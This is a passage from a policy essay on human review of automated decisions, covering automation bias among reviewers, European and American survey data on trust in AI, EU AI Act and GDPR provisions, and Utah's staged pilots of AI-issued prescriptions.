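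Many offices create the same problem by requiring a written reason only when someone overrules the computer, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove that advantage but mean more typing. The results also suggest that an agency shouldn't choose its biggest AI enthusiasts as reviewers.

An *independent first judgement* means that the reviewer decides before seeing the system's answer. The EDPS recommends considering this for tasks that aren't urgent, partly because it reveals how often people change their minds to agree with the software. The protection is only partial, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the AI contradicted it. Deciding first also removes much of the time saved by the software, so an agency might reserve it for a sample of cases or for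 the most serious decisions.

Better information about the individual case can help more than a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the uncertainty is large (1.4 to 13.9 points). Because the doctors saw both aids together, it is unclear which one worked. Reviewers may also start to trust the traffic light as uncritically as they trusted the recommendation.

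Pointing reviewers to the evidence can also save time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded to a claim. With the assistant citing relevant passages, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and needed over 25% less time for each legal requirement. A date in a contract is easy to verify once the reviewer has found the page, which may be why citations worked better here than for some of the dermatology questions.

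General explanations of how the software reached its answer are less dependable. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Reviewers can't improve without feedback, and many never find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback. A benefits agency could tell its handlers which of their decisions a court or an appeals team reversed, although this would reveal few of the mistakes in decisions that nobody appealed.

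*Planted test cases* provide faster feedback. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tell the screener whether he or she caught them. An agency could do the same with old claims whose correct answers it knows. If its software is wrong 0.5% of the time and a handler reviews 40 claims a day, the handler gets a real error about once a week. One planted error a day would make errors six times as frequent and give the handler a reason to stay alert.

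The agency can also use planted cases to measure the rates in the inequality, if it includes correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Without such a test, the rate at which reviewers agree with the software is hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system was usually right or that the officers rarely questioned it. It would be more useful to know how often they agreed with the system when it was wrong.

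### Looking beyond the single case

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. The inequality at the start of this section is a minimum condition for synergy, since it includes the errors people introduce.

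The framework also separates oversight of individual outputs from oversight of the system as a whole. At a benefits agency, a case handler might correct one refusal, while an analyst might compare thousands of refusals and notice that the software misreads foreign payslips. A compliance officer could then require the provider to fix the error.

The analyst can remove far more errors than the handler. If 80 of the software's 200 errors come from misreading foreign payslips, repairing that fault removes all 80 and spoils no correct decisions, whereas reviewing all 10,000 files removed only a net 22. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and handlers who read files carefully are well placed to report it. Gaube and colleagues apply their template to several fields, but they have not yet measured whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

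### Dignity, appeals and blame

Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it should respect the people affected, let them contest decisions and ensure that someone answers for the result. *Better together* argues that human oversight can make decisions fairer by taking account of individual circumstances, and that the AI Act only partly puts this aim into practice. For example, an applicant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital may need someone who can listen and make an exception, even if the software applied the rule correctly.

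This is a good reason to involve people, but it doesn't justify having someone approve every output. An applicant hasn't been heard if a handler signs the refusal without speaking to her. Review after an objection serves her better and may also reduce errors, though people who don't object would get no review. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants object, and their cases include 30 of the software's 50 errors. That is an error rate of 6%, well above the 1.6% at which review starts to help. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, reviewing these 500 cases would reduce the total number of errors from 50 to about 37, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would raise it to about 120.

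The reply also fails if the reviewer has no real power to respond to an applicant's circumstances or change the result. Such a reviewer can still be blamed. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against making people responsible for preventing harm they can't prevent.

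The EDPS compares this to aviation, where investigators who settle on "pilot error" may overlook poor training, confusing controls or pressure from the airline. Both the individual and the organisation can be at fault, as when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme. US accident investigators criticised the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention, a problem that blaming only the driver would not have fixed.

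Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI system's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against England's health service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation.

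Such notes protect careful reviewers, but they are not enough to assign responsibility fairly. Investigators would also need to know how many files the reviewer had that day, what the screen displayed and what happened to colleagues who overruled the system. If the agency allowed five seconds for each refusal, the manager who set that pace should be held responsible for the missed errors before the handler named on the letter.

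## Has the public grown more comfortable with AI, and does it still want a human to decide?

Europeans use AI far more than they did in 2020, but surveys don't show that they trust it more, and most still want people involved in important decisions. Being comfortable with AI can mean at least four things: using it, trusting it, accepting that others use it, and accepting decisions made without a human. Someone claiming unemployment benefit may use a chatbot every day but doubt what it tells her about benefit law. She may accept that the agency uses software to sort its post, but object strongly if software refuses her claim without anyone reading it.

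*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) measured use, trust and acceptance separately. The study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The consultancy KPMG helped to fund the work.

| Share of people who | All 47 countries | Advanced economies |
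|---|---|---|
| Intentionally use AI regularly | 66% | 58% |
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 46% | 39% |
| Accept AI systems at least moderately | 72% | 65% |

In this survey, nearly three quarters of people accept AI at least "moderately", but fewer than half trust it, so a journalist could give a different impression of public opinion depending on which figure they reported. In Australia and New Zealand, only 15% to 17% accept AI highly or completely.

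The European Commission blurred a similar distinction when it announced the results of a Eurobarometer, one of its regular opinion surveys. *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. This apparently refers to the 53% who agreed that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace". Someone can believe that AI decides accurately and still not want it to decide. In the same survey, 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work.

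### Use has grown, but trust has not

The longest European series comes from Eurobarometer surveys on whether robots are a good thing for society because they help people do their jobs or carry out daily tasks at home. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* gives the first two results. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) gives the change since 2017 and the latest result, which is based on interviews with 26,415 people in all 27 member states in April and May 2024.

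| Year | Subject of the question | Good for society | Need careful management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robots | 76% | 91% |
| 2014 | Robots | 72% | 89% |
| 2017 | Robots and AI | 68% | 88% |
| 2024 | Robots and AI | 63% | 84% |

Approval fell by 13 points between 2012 and 2024. Part of the fall may reflect the change of subject, since respondents may have pictured a factory arm in 2012 and a chatbot in 2024. But approval also fell between 2017 and 2024, when the question covered both robots and AI. The share who wanted careful management also fell, though by less, so people haven't simply become more cautious about everything.

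Other answers from the 2024 survey are also mixed. Over seven years, the share who thought the latest digital technologies were good for the economy fell from 75% to 62%, and the share who thought they were good for society fell from 64% to 56%. But the share who feared that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they create also fell, from 74% to 66%. The share with a positive view of robots and AI at work barely changed, from 61% to 62%, although the two surveys asked about this slightly differently.

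Trust has fallen more quickly since chatbots became popular. Gillespie and colleagues found that, across 17 countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%, with some of the largest increases in Estonia, Finland and the Netherlands. The researchers suggest that people learned more about AI's limits by using it. That is plausible, but people also read a lot of alarming news about AI in those two years, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

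Meanwhile, use of AI kept growing. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. It also reports that 32.7% of Europeans had used generative AI in the previous three months to produce text or images on request. The figure was 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that around 40% of respondents to a Eurobarometer from February and March 2026 said they used such tools at least weekly. Because the questions differ, the gap between 32.7% and 40% doesn't measure growth, but 69% of existing users in 2026 said they were using the tools more than they had a year earlier.

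People can use a tool they don't trust if it saves them time or if they feel they have no choice. Half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. In the researchers' statistical model of how often employees use AI at work, trust was a very weak predictor, with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for knowledge of AI and confidence in using it. So the number of people who use chatbots is poor evidence of how many would let software decide whether they get a loan.

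Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the result. Wording still matters, however. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Without that option, many of the 37% would have had to pick a side. An enthusiast could also use these figures to report that nearly half of Americans aren't mainly concerned, while a critic could report that fewer than one in ten are mainly excited.

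### Who do people want to decide?

Opinions depend heavily on what the software does. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 67% of Europeans had a positive view of using digital technologies, including AI, to improve workers' safety. They were almost evenly split on using them to allocate tasks and shifts (49% positive, 44% negative). Most had a negative view of using them to select job applicants (57%) or to fire workers automatically (78%).

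Some of the countries where people most favour AI at work are also the most opposed to automatic firing. In Denmark, 86% had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, the highest share in the EU, yet 94% had a negative view of automatic firing. The figures for Sweden were 79% and 95%. In Poland, by contrast, a third of people had a positive view of automatic firing. General enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether people would accept removing a human from a serious decision.

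The word "automatically" also matters. The question about selecting applicants did not specify whether a recruiter would be involved, so some of the 57% may have objected to any use of software. Other respondents may have had no objection because they assumed a recruiter would make the final choice.

Gillespie and colleagues asked more directly how to divide managers' decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and the allocation of work between people and AI. The most popular answer, from 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI. Another 29% wanted an equal split, 14% wanted only humans, 10% wanted AI to have the larger share and 2% wanted AI alone. Most respondents therefore accepted a role for AI but wanted humans to have at least an equal share in the decisions.

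These percentages are hard to turn into a working procedure. The supermarket chain could describe its hiring as mostly human because a recruiter makes every final choice, even though nobody opens the 2,700 lowest-ranked CVs. Applicants who prefer "75% human" might be satisfied with that, or they might have expected someone to open their CV.

Americans make a similar distinction between help and control in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Most were open to AI for various administrative and medical tasks, but respondents largely didn't want it to work without human oversight. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding health insurance claims. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

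People were warier of AI in insurance claims than in some clinical work. This may also be relevant to benefits claims, where an institution likewise decides whether someone gets money they may badly need. One reason for the wariness may be that patients expect a doctor to want them to get better, whereas an insurer saves money by refusing a claim. People may suspect that an insurer would use software to refuse more claims, however accurate the software was.

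Patients also care about their relationship with doctors, and a more accurate diagnosis wouldn't remove the worry that AI will harm it. In the same survey, 47% expected AI to make this relationship worse and only 10% expected it to improve (Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

People seem willing to accept a slower, more expensive court process to have a human judge. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 participants. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if one would hear their case. They trusted algorithmic judges least in emotionally complex cases (a custody dispute, for example).

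Few opinion surveys make people choose between human review and something else they want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but respondents didn't have to give anything up by saying so. "Human control" could also mean anything from preventing an AI takeover to having a clerk check insurance claims. It would be more useful to ask benefits applicants whether they would wait three extra weeks for a person to decide. Many might prefer a quick decision by software, with a right to human review if it refused them. That arrangement would combine automatic approvals with the White Paper's human review after a decision takes effect.

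### Do regular users want less human review?

The 2024 Eurobarometer suggests that people who are more familiar with AI are also more likely to want safeguards. Among people who knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff, 79% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 46% of those who didn't know. The first group was also more likely to consider each of the five proposed rules important, including a ban on fully automated decisions. The largest difference was over involving workers in the design and adoption of new technologies, which 86% of the first group and 70% of the second considered important.

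Similarly, managers had the most positive view of AI at work of any occupational group (80%) and were the most likely to consider each rule important. People under 55 were more positive about AI than older people and also keener on rules. These groups may simply have stronger opinions about workplaces in general. Knowing about an employer's systems is also different from using AI often. The European Commission questioned people only once, so its results can't show how anyone's views changed with experience.

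The trend in Gillespie and colleagues' survey is consistent with this conclusion. As AI use spread between 2022 and 2024, the share of people in the 17 countries who said that safeguards in organisations would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%. In the full survey, 84% said they would be more willing to trust a system if a human could correct, override or challenge its output.

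Other safeguards had about as much support as the 84% for human override. In the same survey, 83% wanted international standards, 82% wanted clear accountability, and 86% wanted a right to keep their data out of the system. Hardly anyone objects to a safeguard that seems to have no drawbacks. The survey supports the claim that people want human override, but not that they want it more than other protections.

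For now, greater familiarity with AI seems to go with greater acceptance of it and at least as much demand for limits on it. People who have used AI for ten years could still come to care less about having a human decide.

### What makes people more or less comfortable

Google wrote in 2019 that people lose confidence in a system much faster than in a human who makes the same error. It warned that after a single bad experience they may ignore safety-critical advice from a system that is almost always right. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*.

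Google relied on Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2014), which describes five experiments. In some of them, participants predicted how well business students would do, then chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a person or by a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

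Later experiments suggest that people don't start out disliking algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. This is compatible with the earlier study, where aversion depended largely on having seen the algorithm perform. People may expect a machine to be nearly perfect and then judge it harshly when it isn't.

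This could complicate human oversight. A benefits agency that publishes its software's errors may lose public confidence even if the software makes fewer mistakes than its staff did, while one that hides them may keep confidence it doesn't deserve. Publishing the staff's error rate alongside the software's would let people compare the two fairly, although the experiments suggest that some would still prefer the staff.

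In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to use the model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly, and they did better as a result. How much they could change made little difference. This is useful for system designers but also worrying, because a nearly powerless override may reassure people almost as well as a real one.

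The chance to appeal may similarly make the people affected more willing to accept AI decisions. Google thought users who doubted a system's accuracy would be unlikely to accept it for anything significant without a way to contest the result. It also thought a phone call with someone who can review the case was better than an email address for complaints. This fits the experiments on control, but Google gave no figures for how much an appeal reassures people. Google would also benefit if a right of appeal made customers accept more automation.

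People also judge the organisation behind the system. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of trust, the strongest factor by far was people's belief that existing safeguards were adequate and their confidence in the institutions using AI (0.62). Expected benefits mattered less (0.23), and concerns about risks mattered little (−0.08). These are statistical associations, so people who already trust AI may also be more inclined to believe that the safeguards work.

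In advanced economies, 42% of people had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with about 20% for healthcare institutions. A benefits agency might therefore meet more resistance than a hospital using the same program, and better software won't solve this problem.

Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, which is a problem if they are also supposed to catch its mistakes. The researchers caution against treating the lower trust in advanced economies as a defect, since it may be a reasonable response to weak safeguards.

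### Automatic lifts

Many passengers were nervous when lifts lost their attendants. Google used this in 2019 as an example of how to build trust in a machine. Early automatic lifts had a stop button and soothing recorded voices, which Google said gave crucial reassurance to people used to an attendant. Its source was a 2015 story by the American radio network NPR, so this is an anecdote and not a measurement of what changed passengers' minds.

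The stop button gave passengers some control, whereas the recorded voice changed only how they felt. Similarly, a benefits agency could protect applicants by giving them a phone number for someone with the power to suspend a refusal, which might also make them more comfortable. Putting a caseworker's name and a friendly sentence at the bottom of an automated letter might make them more comfortable too, but wouldn't protect them.

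Lifts are also unusually easy to get used to. Passengers notice at once if a lift stops between floors, and after a few hundred uneventful trips they have good grounds for trusting it. Someone who receives a letter refusing them benefits usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake, and may get only one such letter in their life. Repeated experience is therefore much less likely to give people good reasons to be comfortable with automated benefits decisions.

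### Driverless taxis

Most early surveys about driverless cars asked people about something they had never tried. *European Perceptions of Autonomous and Robotized Cars* (Fortunati, Lugano and Manganelli, 2019) cites a 2014 Pew survey in which 48% of Americans said they would ride in one and 50% said they would not. Its review of earlier research also found that a fully autonomous car with no driving controls did not appeal to people, and that frequent drivers were less open to self-driving cars than people who rarely drove. Losing control seems to have bothered people as much as the danger did.

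Europeans were more positive when the question included a person. In the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 496*, a face-to-face survey of 27,656 people, a majority said they would feel comfortable in an automated vehicle with a human operator inside to supervise it. This doesn't show that Europeans are comfortable with driverless taxis, which have no operator inside.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. According to the company's own published analyses, its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

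Paid Waymo rides show that some people are willing to use the service, at least on the routes and at the prices Waymo offers. They don't show how comfortable everyone else is, including nearby cyclists, who are also at risk but didn't choose the taxi. A survey of riders alone would leave out those cyclists and mostly reach people who were comfortable enough to get in.

An AI system with a good average safety record can still make strange mistakes. Suppose a driverless taxi entered a stretch of road closed for construction and tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic. Most human drivers would avoid this mistake because they would understand why the police car was there.

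If people react as they did in the experiments on algorithm aversion, one widely shared video of a driverless car making such a mistake could reduce their confidence more than millions of uneventful miles increase it. Even a passenger who is comfortable riding without a driver after dozens of safe trips might still want a way to stop the car, and might expect a person to be able to intervene when it does something strange.

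## Should oversight requirements loosen as comfort grows?

In 2019 Google wrote that the rules for AI would have to evolve with social priorities and attitudes as well as with the technology. One could argue from this that some human oversight exists only to reassure people, and that it can be dropped as they gain experience with AI and need less reassurance.

The first step is true, but it applies to little of what the law requires. Most oversight is more like the stop button in early automatic lifts, which reassured passengers but also stopped the lift, than the soothing voice, which only reassured them. Before dropping a measure, an organisation has to find out what it does besides reassure people, and it can't learn that by asking them how they feel.

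The second step holds where people can see how well a system works, as lift passengers can. It is doubtful for benefits decisions. Surveys so far also show use of AI growing without a matching rise in trust.

The third step fails if people are comfortable because the safeguard exists. If a bank's customers have stopped worrying about its software because they know they can have a person review and reverse a refusal, removing that review may bring the worry back. A survey taken while the safeguard is in place is poor evidence of how people would feel without it.

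### What would change in the White Paper's examples

| White Paper example | What it does besides reassure | What more comfort would change |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human may reject a benefits claim | Can correct a wrong refusal before someone loses their income | Nothing |
| A human can review a refused card application afterwards | Can reverse a wrong refusal | Fewer applicants would ask for a review |
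| A driverless car has a stop button or procedure | Can prevent some crashes | An employee who rides along only to calm passengers could go |
| A driverless car stops when visibility is low | Prevents crashes when the sensors are unreliable | Nothing |

The rules in the card example don't need to change as comfort grows, because the work shrinks when fewer people ask for a review. Suppose a lender refuses 200,000 applications a year and 5% of those applicants ask for a human review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours. If people become more comfortable and only 1% ask, the reviews take about 330 hours. Abolishing the right would save those remaining hours, but the 2,000 people who still wanted a review could not get one.

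### The case for loosening

Oversight can reduce people's access to a service. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the US state of Utah is testing AI that prescribes medicines, and Zach Boyd, the director of its AI office, gave staff shortages, long waits and high prices as reasons. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental healthcare. A patient who runs out of antidepressants because no doctor is free to renew the prescription is also harmed, though nobody would record this as an AI error.

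Some systems also outperform their reviewers, who may then add more errors than they remove. Google argues that if an imperfect system does better than existing practice at a life-saving task, it may be irresponsible not to use it.

These are good reasons to loosen some requirements, but they don't depend on how comfortable the public is. The usefulness of review depends on whether reviewers catch serious errors or make the system's decisions worse.

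People's comfort with AI matters more when they can choose whether to use it. In its 2019 paper, Google considered it acceptable to delegate even high-stakes decisions to a machine, provided that people have a meaningful choice and can change their minds. Someone with acne who prefers an app to a dermatologist has that choice if they can afford the dermatologist. A person claiming unemployment benefit doesn't, because they can't take the claim to another agency that still employs case handlers.

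### The case against

Comfort is weak evidence of safety because most people see only a few decisions. Software that gets one decision in 100 wrong makes 10,000 mistakes in every million decisions, but almost nine out of ten people who deal with it 12 times will experience no errors and may be entirely comfortable with it.

The errors may also fall mainly on a minority. Suppose software handles 100,000 benefit claims. It gets one in 1,000 wrong for the 95,000 people with simple records, which makes 95 errors, and one in ten wrong for the 5,000 who have worked abroad, which makes 500. A survey of all claimants could show overwhelming support for ending human review, although the 5% who have worked abroad would bear 84% of the errors. The right to a fair decision is supposed to protect people in this position, so the majority can't waive it for them.

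Reviewers become comfortable too, and then check less carefully. Google recommended varying which tasks people and machines do, so that people keep their skills and the confidence to question the machine. If comfort makes each review less effective, it is often better to improve the review, for example by planting errors for reviewers to catch, before considering whether to cut it.

Opinion can also change quickly. The research organisation GovAI warned in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needs. A requirement tied to comfort would be weakest when an accident followed a long quiet period, and would tighten only after people had been hurt. A benefits agency, for example, would dismiss its reviewers in the quiet years and then have to recruit and train new ones during a scandal.

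Tying the rules to comfort would also give companies the wrong incentive. Google points out that organisations have more reason to invest in safeguards if doing so reduces their regulatory burden. By the same logic, they would have more reason to invest in advertising if comfort reduced that burden.

People's discomfort with a system deserves more attention than their comfort. If many applicants complain that refusals make no sense, they may have noticed a fault that the agency's tests missed, and investigating is a small burden compared with the harm of leaving the fault in place. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, since people who don't know that software decided their case have no reason to complain about it.

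### Decisions that should stay human

If a human must always decide criminal guilt, as Google holds, neither public comfort nor better accuracy would be enough to remove the judge.

The best argument for keeping a human decision-maker concerns responsibility. Google argued against legal personhood for AI by calling responsibility "an intrinsically human property" and asking how anyone could punish a machine without consciousness or feelings. A judge who sends someone to prison has to answer for the decision and knows what losing years of one's life would mean. A defendant can reasonably demand both of whoever decides the case, in addition to a correct verdict.

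Critics can reply that this principle would harm innocent people. Suppose a country's judges convict 200 innocent people a year, and software would convict only 50 of them. Keeping the decision human then means 150 more wrongful convictions a year. Defenders of human judgment should admit this harm instead of assuming that the software will always be worse.

Letting software flag convictions as doubtful, but never convict anyone, would reduce the harm. A judge would have to review each flagged conviction. If judges acted on 60% of the warnings about those 150 people, 90 of them would go free. Some guilty people would presumably go free as well, and judges might come to treat the absence of a warning as proof of guilt.

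Another reply is that human reasoning is no more transparent than a machine's. Google notes in its later paper that nobody can be sure whether the reasons a person gives are what drove the decision. That is true of judges, but an appeal court can still check whether a judge's stated reasons fit the law and the evidence.

Experiments in which people trust human judges more than algorithmic ones can't justify a permanent oversight requirement, because people's answers might be different in 20 years. Reasons of dignity and responsibility don't depend on those answers, but they apply to few decisions. Criminal guilt is the clearest case, and taking a child away from its parents may be another. These reasons don't apply to refusing someone a credit card, or to a speeding fine from an automatic camera if the driver can contest it in court. A parliament could still repeal a permanent requirement,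 even for criminal guilt, but better software or a friendlier public would not be enough reason to do so.

### What EU law lets count

Public acceptance is not among the Article 7 criteria for changing the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Growing familiarity may even support treating a use as high-risk. The Commission has to consider how widely people use a system, since wider use puts more people at risk, and whether they can realistically opt out, which becomes harder once, for example, every bank uses similar software.

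Under one criterion, significant concerns about likely harm can help put a use on the list if they are shown by evidence such as documented allegations to national authorities. No criterion covers public satisfaction, so a favourable opinion poll could not help take a use off the list, and this asymmetry seems right.

Comfort could still affect how much oversight a listed system needs. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a provider might argue that experienced users are part of the context. Experience can reduce risk if recruiters have learned which CVs the software misreads. But Article 14 also treats excessive trust in the output as a danger, so users who have relaxed without learning the software's errors would need more support.

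Article 9, on risk management, leaves more room for loosening. It requires a provider to judge the remaining risks "acceptable" but doesn't specify to whom. As people get used to software that sorts job applicants, providers and the experts who draft technical standards may come to accept error rates they would have rejected in 2024, without anyone having decided to lower the level of protection. A harmonised standard could limit this drift by requiring providers to record the basis for their judgement. An inspector could then object if a provider had relied on a customer satisfaction survey instead of error rates.

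Data protection law treats comfort with automation as an individual choice. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can explicitly consent to an automated decision and still ask for human intervention afterwards. People who trust the software can therefore use it without removing protection from those who don't. This works for someone choosing between lenders, but much less well for a benefits claimant, whose consent is hardly free if refusing could delay payment.

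### Political pressure in 2026

The EU spent much of 2026 simplifying its digital rules. It postponed the high-risk duties, and the Commission's proposal on Article 22 would make it easier to automate decisions on contracts. Supporters cited cost, legal certainty and the late technical standards, not people growing more comfortable with AI.

There was also pressure in the other direction. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. A government could endorse that and still let software refuse credit card applications without a person checking. Keeping control of how AI develops has little to do with having a person check each decision, which can be easy to miss when both are called human control.

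Elected politicians can legitimately take public feeling into account when they change the law. They have to defend the change in public, and in the EU the courts can strike it down if it violates fundamental rights. A clause that automatically relaxed oversight whenever survey results passed a set threshold would skip both checks.

### Track record as the trigger

A system's track record is a better reason to loosen oversight than comfort, because it at least concerns how well the system works. Utah's pilot programs use track records in this way. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can temporarily relax a rule for a single AI product and supervise the results, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

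In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, which resemble the White Paper's review before effect, then review after effect, then spot checks. The table compares these stages with the Utah Office of AI Policy's description of an earlier agreement, under which the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines.

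| | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | Legion: renewals of psychiatric medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve beforehand | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each prescription | First 250 requests |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A random sample each month |
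| Agreement with physicians | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must also have written state approval and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. KSL reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make it slightly longer.

The plan resembles how a young doctor earns independence. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in its criticism of Utah's first pilot that human prescribers need years of education, supervised training, standardised tests and a licence. Nolla's stages provide the supervised part. But unlike a doctor's competence, the software's performance can change overnight, because an update can alter every prescription.

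Setting the stages in advance makes it harder for a company to argue for less review whenever review becomes expensive, and it doesn't oblige the state to loosen anything. In Utah's first pilot, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. By then the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

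Doctors still objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, since patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In the same letter, the board complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Boyd told KSL that members of the board were involved in the Nolla pilot from the planning stage.

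### What a staged schedule needs

The first requirement is a meaningful measure. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in Doctronic's early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, or 97% after a second physician's review. Under a threshold like Nolla's, the system would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The reviewers were the company's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports.

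The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. An agreement rate counts every disagreement the same, whether it is about two equally good creams or a dangerous allergy. Agreement also rises when reviewers stop paying attention. If a physician approves everything, the agreement rate is 100%, so the schedule can reduce review because physicians have grown comfortable with the software.

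To prevent this, physicians could write their own prescription before seeing the AI's, at least for a sample of patients, and people outside the company could judge how serious the disagreements are. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots Utah launched in October have outside evaluators.

The stages must also be long enough for the level of risk. If Nolla's AI agreed with physicians only 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have a nearly one-in-five chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100 patients. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Stages of that size may be tolerable for acne creams but would be far too small for heart medicines.

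There must also be a way back to closer review. ABC News describes conditions only for moving forward. The state can step in, and for Doctronic it reserved the right to require changes if it observed risks, but an official would first have to notice a problem and win an argument with the company. Automatic triggers would be safer. For example, a serious adverse event, a run of harmful disagreements or a substantial change to the model could each return the pilot to the previous stage until the company showed that the system was safe again.

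The later checks have to be able to set off that trigger. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample would miss all ten in about one month out of three. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that in pilots like these human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Under Nolla's rule, a physician reviews every escalation and side effect. This should catch some of the errors the sample misses, but only if patients report their symptoms.

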